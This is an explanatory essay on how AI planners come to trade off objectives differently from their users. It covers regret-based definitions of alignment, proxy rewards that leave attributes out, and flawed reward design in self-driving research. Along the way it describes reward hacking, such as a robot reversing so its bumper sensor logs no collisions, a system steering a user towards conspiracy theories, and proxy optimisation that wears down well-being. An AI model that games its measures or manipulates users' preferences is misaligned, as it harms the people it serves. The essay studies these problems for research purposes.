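# Preference misalignment between users and AI planners with several objectives: how it arises and how it can be surfaced

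## Objectives, weights and what counts as a mismatch

An AI planner chooses a course of action, either by optimising a numerical objective or by working from a written request. Examples include a robot finding its way around a building and a language-model agent (a large language model that uses tools to plan and act for a user) booking a trip or buying a laptop. Most planners serve several objectives that conflict with each other. For example, the quickest route may be crowded, and the cheapest flight may leave at five in the morning. A planner may settle these conflicts differently from how its user would. Preference misalignment occurs when, because of this difference, the plan the planner ranks highest is not the best one available by the user's own preferences.

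A mismatch can arise even when a planner runs exactly as its engineers intended. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes lakes where a dam operator weighs irrigation against flood risk, and wind farms where higher output wears the turbines out sooner. A dam controller can strike a balance between irrigation and flood risk that people on the shore would reject.

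### A delivery robot with three routes

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, study a mobile robot that carries packages through a building. It should arrive soon, avoid collisions and keep out of areas where people would find it intrusive. Suppose such a robot has three routes. Route A takes 10 minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions per trip, and crosses 3 private rooms. Route B takes 15 minutes, with 0.1 expected collisions, and crosses 2 private rooms. Route C takes 20 minutes, with 0.1 expected collisions, and crosses no private rooms. Intrusiveness, unlike time and collisions, has no natural unit, so Sukkerd and colleagues count how often the robot enters each kind of area. Counting private rooms is a simple version of this.

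A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other available plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Route A qualifies because no other route is as fast, and route C because no other route avoids private rooms altogether. Route B also qualifies because neither A nor C matches it on every objective. A is faster than B but has more collisions and crosses more rooms. C ties with B on collisions and crosses fewer rooms, but takes five minutes longer. Choosing among the three requires a judgement about how much a minute, a collision and a room each matter, which a more detailed map would not provide.

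The map does supply the rest. Planners of this kind usually work with a Markov decision process, a model of how actions change the world:

M = (S, A, P, C)

S is the set of states, here the robot's location and speed setting. A is the set of actions, such as driving to the next junction or slowing to half speed. P gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on how the robot reached the current state. C gives the cost of taking an action in a state. Many researchers instead use a reward function R, which is C with the sign reversed.

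A policy is a rule that tells the robot what to do in every state:

π : S → A

Following a policy from the loading bay produces a trip, with some expected number of minutes, collisions and rooms. Routes A, B and C are the trips that three different policies produce. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, which means that someone has to turn three kinds of cost into one. The usual device is a weighted sum:

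C(s, a) = w₁ · minutes(s, a) + w₂ · collisions(s, a) + w₃ · rooms(s, a)

Each weight sets how much one unit of its objective adds to the total cost. Because expectations add up, the expected cost of a whole route is the same weighted sum of its expected totals for the three objectives. Every route here is best under some set of weights, though in other problems some Pareto-optimal plans are not best under any. In this example, the user's weights are 1 for a minute, 10 for a collision and 4 for a room, and the planner's are 1, 10 and 1.

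| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private rooms | Cost, user's weights | Cost, planner's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | 26 | 17 |
| B | 15 | 0.1 | 2 | 24 | 18 |
| C | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

The user would choose C, but the planner chooses A. The weights can be read as exchange rates. For this user, avoiding a collision is worth 10 minutes and avoiding a private room is worth 4. Switching from A to C adds 10 minutes but avoids 0.3 collisions (worth 3 minutes) and 3 private rooms (worth 12), a net benefit worth 5 minutes to the user. The planner's weight for a private room is only 1 minute, so the same improvements are worth 6 minutes, less than the 10 added, and the planner stays with A.

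Those 5 minutes are the user's regret, which is how much worse the planner's plan is than the best available plan, measured by the user's preferences. Route A is better by 4 on the planner's own totals, but regret doesn't use those totals.

If the weights on minutes and collisions stay fixed and only the weight on rooms varies, route A is best when a room is worth less than 2 minutes, B when it is worth between 2 and 2.5, and C when it is worth more. Each route is therefore right for somebody, and nothing about route A itself would alert the user to a mismatch.

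### Weights, plans or regret

Comparing the two sets of weights directly is a poor way to define the mismatch, because only the ratios between weights affect which plan wins. Doubling the user's weights to 2, 20 and 8 changes the costs to 52, 48 and 42, but C still has the lowest. Hayes and colleagues follow a common convention and make the weights sum to 1, which removes this ambiguity but can make the disagreement look broader than it is. The user's weights become roughly 0.07, 0.67 and 0.27, and the planner's 0.08, 0.83 and 0.08. All three numbers differ, although the user and the planner disagree only about what a room is worth in minutes.

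*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of reward functions that lead to the same optimal policies in every environment. These functions can differ by potential shaping as well as by a positive scaling factor. In potential shaping, the designer assigns each state a number, which the agent gains on arriving and loses on leaving. Over a full trip these gains and losses cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so the ranking of trips does not change.

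The planner's weights can also really differ from the user's without changing the choice in a particular case. A planner that values a room at 3 minutes has a different weight from the user, but it computes 23, 22 and 21 and still chooses C. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that infinitely many reward functions share an optimal policy, so a difference between the human's rewards and the robot's does not by itself show misalignment.

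The opposite problem, where a slight error in the reward function ruins the outcome, is more worrying. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward M before returning to the common state for a long wait. Suppose the reward function also assigns M/20 to the intermediate state, as a designer might do to encourage progress. The agent then maximizes that function by staying in the intermediate state forever, receiving M/20 at every step. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

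Distance between reward functions has some value as a measure. Gleave and colleagues prove that their distance, which ignores scaling and shaping, gives an upper bound on regret. But the bound rises as the planner looks further ahead, and there is no corresponding lower bound, because even opposite reward functions cause no regret where actions make no difference to what happens.

Comparing the chosen plans gets closer to what the user cares about, but plans can differ harmlessly. A user who values a room at exactly 2.5 minutes has costs of 21.5, 21 and 21 for routes A, B and C, and loses nothing if the planner takes C when she would have taken B. Plans can also agree by luck. A planner with weights 1, 1 and 4, which treats a collision as one lost minute instead of ten, has costs of 22.4, 23.1 and 20.1, so it takes C, as the original user would. If the building manager then closes the corridor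 on route C, the planner switches to A, but the user would prefer B, which costs 24 by the user's weights, while A costs 26. Gleave and colleagues describe an abstract version in which an agent has learned the user's first choice correctly but swapped the second and third. It behaves perfectly until the first choice is unavailable, and then picks the user's third choice.

Brown and colleagues define alignment by regret, with a tolerance ε. Given the human's reward function, a policy is ε-value aligned in an environment if

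V_best(s) − V_planner(s) ≤ ε, for every state s

V_best(s) is the expected total reward, by the human's reward function, of the best policy from state s onwards, and V_planner(s) is that of the policy under examination. Setting ε to zero gives exact alignment. From the loading bay, the robot on route A has a gap of 5, so it fails any tolerance below 5. The phrase "for every state" makes the definition stricter than it looks, since the robot must also do well from a corridor that it would enter only after a wrong turn. For a planner that always optimises its own reward function, exact alignment comes down to a condition on sets: every policy that is optimal for the planner must also be optimal for the human. That deals with ties properly. A planner that values a room at 2.5 minutes is indifferent between B and C, and it fails for the original user even on a day when it happens to take C. (Brown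 and colleagues want the definition mainly in order to build short tests for alignment.)

The tolerance ε is meaningful only once a unit is fixed, because doubling the user's weights doubles the regret. In the robot example, the unit can be minutes of the user's time. Some theorists instead divide regret by the gap between the best and worst available outcomes. This removes the unit but makes the result depend on which options are available. With three routes, A is the worst for the user and scores 1, the maximum. Adding an absurdly bad fourth route, with a total of 121 under the user's weights, lowers A's score to 0.05, although A is just as bad for the user as before.

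Regret also doesn't show whether the user would have been better off without the planner. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that most notions of regret, including that of Brown and colleagues, measure the distance from the best case and so cannot separate a disappointing result from a harmful one. They propose two other reference points: the baseline value, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the "orthogonal" value, which is that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to the degree that it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. In their toy grid world the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has lost about half the value people would have had without it. In the delivery robot example, route A has a regret of 5 whether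 it helps the user or not. It is an improvement if the user would otherwise carry the package at a cost of 40, but it makes things worse if a colleague was going that way anyway and the cost would have been 22.

Regret with a tolerance is nevertheless the best of the three here, because it measures how much worse the mismatch makes the plan for the user and ignores differences that don't make it worse. Given a fixed set of available plans and a fixed outcome for each, a planner and a user are misaligned in their preferences if a plan that is best by the planner's objective is worse than the best available plan, by the user's preferences, by more than ε. The user's preferences need not take the form of weights. With ε at zero, this is the standard that Sukkerd and colleagues applied when they sorted the scenarios in their experiment into "preference-aligned" and "preference-misaligned" ones.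 They gave each participant a price list, in dollars per unit of each objective, so that there was a definite best route.

This standard is demanding, and other researchers use the word "alignment" for a weaker one. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, causes no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. The action may be inefficient or even fail. A robot on route A is attempting the delivery, so it may well pass this test if nobody has told it to stay out of private rooms, but its user's regret can still be 5 minutes.

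### Failures that produce the same bad plan

A user who gets the wrong route can't tell from the route alone what went wrong, and different causes need very different fixes.

Suppose the planner has the user's own weights but stops after comparing A and B, and returns B. The user's regret is 3, and more computation would fix the problem. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) distinguishes external alignment in machine learning, where the objective leads to a system that maximises the human's expected utility, from internal alignment, where training produces a model that maximises the objective. Preference misalignment is a failure of external alignment, so its definition refers to the plan that is best by the planner's objective, whether or not the planner finds it.

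*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tests current shopping agents in simulated marketplaces where exactly one product meets every requirement and is also best on every preference the user states. Any positive weights on those preferences would select that product, so wrong weights alone cannot explain a miss. On a catalogue of 2,112 products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought the right one in 90% of runs when the marketplace was neutral. When the marketplace promoted other products, the agent failed in all 50 runs because of a search error, stopping each time at the first of 88 pages of results.

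But the few products the agent had inspected did involve trade-offs, such as a lighter laptop against a longer battery life. The researchers swapped the order in which the request mentioned the two preferences, without giving either priority. When one preference came first, the agents bought the inspected product that was best on it in 45 of 50 purchases. When the other came first, they bought the product that was best on that one in 41 of 50. The agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first. Li and colleagues call this objective drift, and it is a small example of a preference mismatch. A longer search would have found a product that was best on everything, which would have corrected the search error but hidden the drift, because the agents would have had no trade-off to make.

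A false model of the world can also look like a preference mismatch. Suppose the planner has the user's weights, but its map labels the three private rooms on route A as storage cupboards. It computes a cost of 14 for A and takes it. Hayes and colleagues discuss a robot that smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner might object that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is an error of prediction. Or the owner might accept the figure but object that so small a risk was worth taking to save the vase, in which case the fault lies in the utility function. The definition of a mismatch holds the consequences of each plan fixed to separate these two cases. In practice, they can be separated by showing the user the predicted consequences of each plan. If the user disputes the predictions, the model needs repair, but if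 the user accepts them and still disputes the choice, the preferences differ.

Exploiting a loophole is harder to separate from a preference mismatch. Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups: those where the reward signal is flawed, and those where the environment has bugs or missing constraints that let the agent bypass the challenge. Suppose the robot's collision count comes from a sensor on its front bumper. Reversing along route C takes the same 20 minutes and records no collisions, so the recorded cost is 20, lower than for any route driven forwards. But the robot still hits things 1.5 times per trip, so the true cost is 35.

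A regret test would also catch this plan, so it can't distinguish wrong weights from a flawed measure, but the Pareto test usually can. Route A is a sensible choice for someone in a hurry. Reversing along C is worse than driving along C on real collisions and no better on anything else, so no set of positive weights on the real outcomes would favour it. The planner has the right weights but measures collisions badly. Usage in the field is broadly compatible with this distinction. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with distinguishing reward hacking from ordinary misspecification of the reward. The distinction is still unclear when a flawed measure happens to produce a plan that some users would like.

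A user's preferences can also change. Suppose a private room is worth 4 minutes to the user on Monday but only 1 minute on Tuesday, when there is a deadline. A robot that takes route C on Tuesday follows Monday's preferences and incurs a regret of 4 by Tuesday's. For ordinary changes like this, it is enough to record when the preferences were held and judge each plan by those the user holds when the robot sets out. The mismatch can be fixed by updating the preferences the system uses, and Hayes and colleagues point out that a system with policies prepared for many different trade-offs can simply switch policies.

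Specifying when preferences are measured does not help when the system itself changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates the exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further exposure at +100. If the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him at every step. No policy is optimal for both the original Bob, who would want no exposure, and the converted Bob, who would always want it. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either tends to reward undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing at all. Regret is well defined here only after someone has chosen which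 Bob's preferences to measure it by, and that choice does not follow from the mathematics.

### A user who asked for speed

The definition is harder to apply when the planner does what the user asked but she later prefers a different route. For example, a new user tells the robot to take the fastest route, and it takes A. Afterwards she sees the three routes side by side and says she would have taken B, which is five minutes slower with a quarter of the collisions. Weights of 1, 20 and 1 would fit her reaction, giving weighted totals of 21 for A, 19 for B and 22 for C, where lower is better.

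Whether this counts as misalignment depends on what "the user's own preferences" means. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates revealed preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, from informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and informed. Revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices people have actually faced, and she had never faced this one. Her instruction records what she thought she wanted before she knew what she would give up for speed. A follows that instruction faultlessly but has a regret of 2 under her informed preferences. The informed reading seems right here, because she asked for speed as a guess about which route would suit her, and the guess was wrong. So the planner and the user were misaligned, even though the planner obeyed her. "Misaligned" describes how a plan relates to a person's preferences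 and doesn't assign blame.

In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a different standard to the same situation. They distinguish the specification, which is the set of conditions a request puts on a plan, from the set of plans the user would accept. A plan is acceptable if it is no worse for the user than the best plan the request allows, within a small tolerance. In the robot example, the benchmark is route A at 21, so A and B are acceptable, while C, at 22, is unacceptable unless the tolerance is at least 1. By this standard, the robot does not fail by taking route A, but the specification fails because it excludes B. The regret test is stricter and counts the missed improvement against the planner. Acceptability is suited to judging whether a user will put up with a plan, but regret better measures whether the planner makes trade-offs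 as the user would.

Two facts about her could reverse the verdict. First, she may have had a real time limit. If the package is a blood sample that spoils after 12 minutes, B was never available to her, and A was right. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by treating one condition in each request as a deal-breaker that no advantage elsewhere can offset. Second, the display may have changed what she values, perhaps by showing the collision figures in red, in which case her situation starts to resemble Bob's. That depends on whether she would have chosen B had she seen the same plain figures before she made the request. Nobody can run that experiment on her afterwards, so any answer must be inferred from her choices on other trips.

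## Objectives missing from the reward function

Engineers can leave objectives out of a reward function, just as a user who asks only for speed leaves out collisions and privacy. Omitting an objective from a weighted sum gives it a weight of zero, which harms the user in some cases but not in others. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers forget about private rooms. With weights of 1, 10 and 0, the sums for routes A, B and C are 14, 16 and 21, so the robot takes A, which has the lowest sum, and the user's regret is 5 minutes. If the engineers forget about collisions instead, the sums are 22, 23 and 20, and the robot takes C, which is the route the user wants anyway.

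### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers met this problem first, in contracts between people. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but people almost never manage to write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

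Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for reasons similar to those that leave contracts incomplete. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and coding for the ones they do think of takes effort. Some things, such as making room for other drivers, are hard to reward, which is one reason driving rewards have missing attributes. Sometimes designers leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even with careful engineering.

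Social norms and courts fill many of the gaps in contracts between people. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and after its training someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in its reward function counts against that. A human mover paid only to carry the boxes would walk around it. Her contract has an implied term about not breaking things, and she would expect to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, including when it would make an exception. For example, nobody may care about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

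Learning a community's norms would probably help more with vases than with the delivery robot's private rooms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat it as a separate research problem from learning one person's preferences. The robot might learn from norms that it is rude to enter a private room, but not that this user would give up 4 minutes to avoid it.

### A planner with part of the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out what an omission can cost. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, called attributes, one for each thing the person values:

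s = (s₁, s₂, …, s_L)

The person's utility U(s) measures how good state s is for her and rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

The planner's designers give it a proxy for U, a reward function that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those. From some starting state, the planner changes the world gradually, by any path that stays within the constraint, until the proxy is as high as it can go. If the proxy has no maximum, the planner raises it without limit.

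Theorem 1 concerns where this ends. If the state converges to a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy does not mention.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an attribute that the proxy omits is still above its minimum in the final state. Lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. The planner could then use those resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy. The proxy was therefore not at its maximum, so the state was not final.

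The proof doesn't depend on how much the person values the unmentioned attribute. That makes the theorem very general, but it also means that she may be happy with the final state if she cares little about what the planner gives up.

### A recommendation feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that ranks content for its users. The designers value four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

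Suppose the floors are all zero and the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 100, the limit, so no objective can rise unless another falls. On the simplest path, revenue and engagement rise together while diversity and well-being fall together.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
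| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first trades gain much more than they lose. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, and lowering diversity from 7 to about 6.8 frees that much. Utility peaks at 20, when the proxy has reached 71% of its maximum. After that, each trade loses more than it gains. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the proxy is at 99% of its maximum and utility has fallen back to its starting value. Gaining the last 1% removes the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being and adds 0.14 points of revenue and engagement.

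### When the loss has no limit

The damage in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. These floors stop the planner at a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem addresses what happens when the floors are lower.

The theorem requires a certain set of states to be compact for every level of utility u, however low. The set contains all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u, whether or not they meet the floors. Compact here means that the set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity. If the world changes far enough in any direction, it therefore either becomes impossible or has a utility below u.

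By Theorem 2, this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u and every proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimising the proxy eventually reduces utility to u or lower whenever the floor for any one of the omitted attributes is low enough.

The important half of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. In that state, lowering an attribute the proxy omits frees resources to raise one it includes. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The planner eventually reaches proxy scores at least this high, so its state also ends up worth less than u. The floor on attribute values must be low enough to allow the omitted attribute to be lowered in this way.

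Lower floors would not make the loss unlimited in the recommendation example, because the square of a negative number is positive. A diversity of −3 would use as much attention as a diversity of 3, so the planner would still stop at zero. Strictly, this breaks the model's rule that C rises with every attribute. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has an example that fits better. A person values happiness x and beauty y equally, with utility x + y, and the constraint is

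2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The proxy includes only happiness. With a floor of zero on beauty, the planner ends at a happiness of about 4.25 and a beauty of zero. With a floor of −10, it ends at a happiness of about 4.32 and a beauty of −10, for a total of −5.7. It has given up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. With a floor of −1,000, it would give up 1,000 units of beauty for practically the same gain.

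Compactness fails when a trade stays worthwhile however far it goes. In Neth's example, utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the planner gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so leaving x out of the proxy does no harm, however low the floor on x is.

### Where the assumptions fail

Neth points out that the compactness condition in Theorem 2 rules out every utility function with a lower bound, so the theorem doesn't apply if there is a limit to how bad things can get for the person. Such a limit means the loss can't be unlimited, but the planner can still choose the same bad state. Neth shows this by passing the utility x + y through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the planner still goes to the same corner.

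Capping the proxy reward has a larger effect. Suppose the reward for the recommendation feed stops rising once revenue and engagement each reach 5. Past that point, freed resources can't raise the reward, so the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works. The planner could stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), but (5, 5, 0, 0) would earn the same reward.

For a missing objective to cause harm, the resource constraint must also bind. If the fastest corridor avoids every private room, a robot that ignores rooms does no harm. Spare resources at the start also help. A feed that starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) has a utility of 12 and uses only 52 of its 100 units. The planner raises the utility to 14.1, which is still 5.9 below the best possible.

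Neth's other objection to Theorem 2 is that it shows what would happen if floors were low enough, and real floors may not be. Neth proposes two conditions that take the floors as they are:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best for the person, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. By Theorem 1, the planner then never ends at a best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The planner then leaves the person worse off than if it had done nothing.

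Both work for utility functions with a lower bound, and I think they better explain when omissions hurt. But Actual Balance is stricter than necessary. In the recommendation example, a feed with no diversity could still reach 17.3, above the starting 16, by sharing its resources among the other three attributes. A feed with no well-being could do the same, so the condition fails. The designers still end up worse off, because the planner reduces both attributes to zero, and the best feed with neither scores only 14.1.

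Finally, the theorems assume that the planner optimises fully. A planner that stops anywhere between the start and (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves the designers better off. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result for very capable agents with a fixed, misspecified objective that scores only outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and highly competent optimisation is catastrophic, but limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The right amount is hard to find because the proxy rises both before and after the best stopping point.

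Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a milder case, in which training has given the agent some of the person's own objective. The agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. Its weight on each quality is

λr + (1 − λ)w if someone evaluates that quality, and (1 − λ)w if nobody does,

where w is the person's weight, r is the evaluator's, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated quality, and typically puts in less. Say two qualities matter equally, the evaluator checks only one (with r = w), each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 50 units of effort. The ideal split is 25 and 25, for a total of 10. With λ at one half, the agent splits its effort 40 and 10,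 for a total of 9.5. As λ approaches 1, the total falls towards 7.1. So an omitted attribute may suffer without reaching its floor.

### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. For both, they assume compactness, a concave utility function (roughly, each further unit adds no more utility than the last) and a convex constraint (roughly, each further unit uses up at least as much of the available resources as the last).

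One remedy is to make the planner hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals the person's utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility, but there may be no gain available. In the recommendation feed example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no spare attention, so utility stays at 16. The planner also has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

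The other remedy is for the person to check the state at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the planner off. She should choose which attributes to reward by their sensitivity, which is how much utility an extra unit of resources would add if spent on that attribute. In the feed, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so she should reward revenue and engagement first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and she should switch the planner off.

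The guarantee of improvement has several conditions. The planner must lower unmentioned attributes only as far as needed to raise the mentioned ones. Otherwise it could greatly reduce well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. It must change the world slowly compared with the interval between checks, and it must not obstruct the person's corrections. The proxy must also contain the J most sensitive attributes, with no tie for Jth place. At (1, 1, 1, 9.8), three attributes tie for the top, so improvement isn't guaranteed with a two-attribute proxy, even though utility is only 12.8 out of a possible 20.

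Combining the remedies does reach the best state. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the planner holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading well-being for engagement then gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. This seems right to me, at least for the combined method. Neth's weaker suggestion is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, which requires her to know only the direction of change. She would stop the feed soon after it passed 20. Even this can fail if the harm is delayed or has some other cause, and the planner's explanations won't help, because they can't include an objective it doesn't have.

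Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another remedy from the economics of contracts, citing Holmström and Milgrom's argument for paying teachers a fixed salary because pay based on test scores would draw effort away from things like creative problem-solving. Likewise, a designer who can't reliably reward a car for cooperative driving may do better to weaken its reward for speed.

### Longer lists of objectives

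The missing attributes can be added to the reward function, but Wang and Huang argue that evaluators can't keep up when an agent has many tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give at least 15 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210. Evaluators who check two qualities per tool would cover at most 67% of the qualities with 5 tools and at most 19% with 20.

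Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without bound. Coverage can shrink while harm stays small if the new qualities matter little. I'm also not convinced by their argument that a single overall score can't solve the problem because one number covers only one dimension. The person's own utility is one number too, and a planner that maximised it would make no mistakes. A single score can work if it responds to every attribute in the right proportions. Their proposed experiment, which would give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that nobody evaluates, would be more informative.

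A reward function can include every objective a person cares about and still weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every attribute the person values but trade them off differently than she would. They prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can lower her utility to a given level or below if and only if her utility is that low in some Pareto-optimal state. In their example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

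Cross and colleagues prove that these proxies exist, but not that designers or training are likely to produce them. One is easy to construct for the recommendation feed. With weights of 100 on revenue and 1 on each of the other attributes, the planner ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Utility there is 10.3, well below the 14.1 the planner reached with two attributes missing.

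## Weights that designers set by trial and error

Designers usually set the weights in a reward function by guessing some numbers, training the system and adjusting the numbers until its behaviour looks right. They seldom derive the weights from anyone's stated preferences. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from the rewards it receives, and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

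A designer who works this way stops adjusting the weights when the system behaves well in tests, but many different weights can pass the same test. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers see it take route A, through three private rooms, and raise the weight on rooms from 1 to 3. The robot now takes route C, so they stop. Any weight above 2.5 would have produced the same route, so they can't tell from this test that the user's weight is 4 rather than 3.

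The difference changes the robot's choice of route in a second building. One route takes 12 minutes and crosses 2 private rooms. Another takes 19 minutes and crosses none, and the risk of collision is the same on both. The user would take the longer route, because avoiding two rooms is worth 8 minutes to her. The robot's weights put that value at only 6 minutes, so it takes the shorter route, and her regret is 1 minute.

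### A crash or a parked car

Early research on self-driving cars contained much larger errors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. It covered ten in detail, mostly through correspondence with their authors, because only one of the ten fully described its learning problem. The eight teams that explained how they had designed their reward functions had all started with a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the objectives by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably.

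Knox and colleagues devised several checks for such reward functions, including a test of preference order that doesn't require knowing the right weights. The designer takes two drives that practically everyone would rank the same way, adds up the rewards for each, and checks that the better drive has the higher total. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten reward functions, and in seven of those the car that crashed scored higher.

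One of the seven reward functions comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision that did the maximum damage, which is the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashed halfway would earn about 500 points and a parked car none. Another of the seven deducted 50 points for a collision and 50 for running out of time, so a car that never set off lost as much as one that crashed.

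These weights don't make crashing attractive in itself. The CARLA car would earn about 1,000 points by arriving, so a good learner would still try to avoid crashes that cut the drive short. But the car would score better by setting off than by staying parked, however dangerous the drive. (One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.)

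### How many collisions are acceptable

A reward function can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still accept far too many crashes. To check for this, Knox and colleagues treat each drive as a gamble. The car arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, while staying parked has a certain result. If G is the total reward for each outcome, driving and staying parked score equally when

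G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Solving for p gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected value for the planner. If success is worth +10, staying parked 0 and a crash −5, then p = 5/15, or 1/3.

Distance per collision is easier to compare with human driving. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. So

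distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 1/2) × route length

If the probability of a successful trip is p = 1/3, there is one successful trip for every two crashes. On a 10 km route, the successful trip covers 10 km and the two trips that end in crashes cover 5 km each, which gives one crash per 10 km driven. Under these rewards, any car that crashes less often than that should be on the road.

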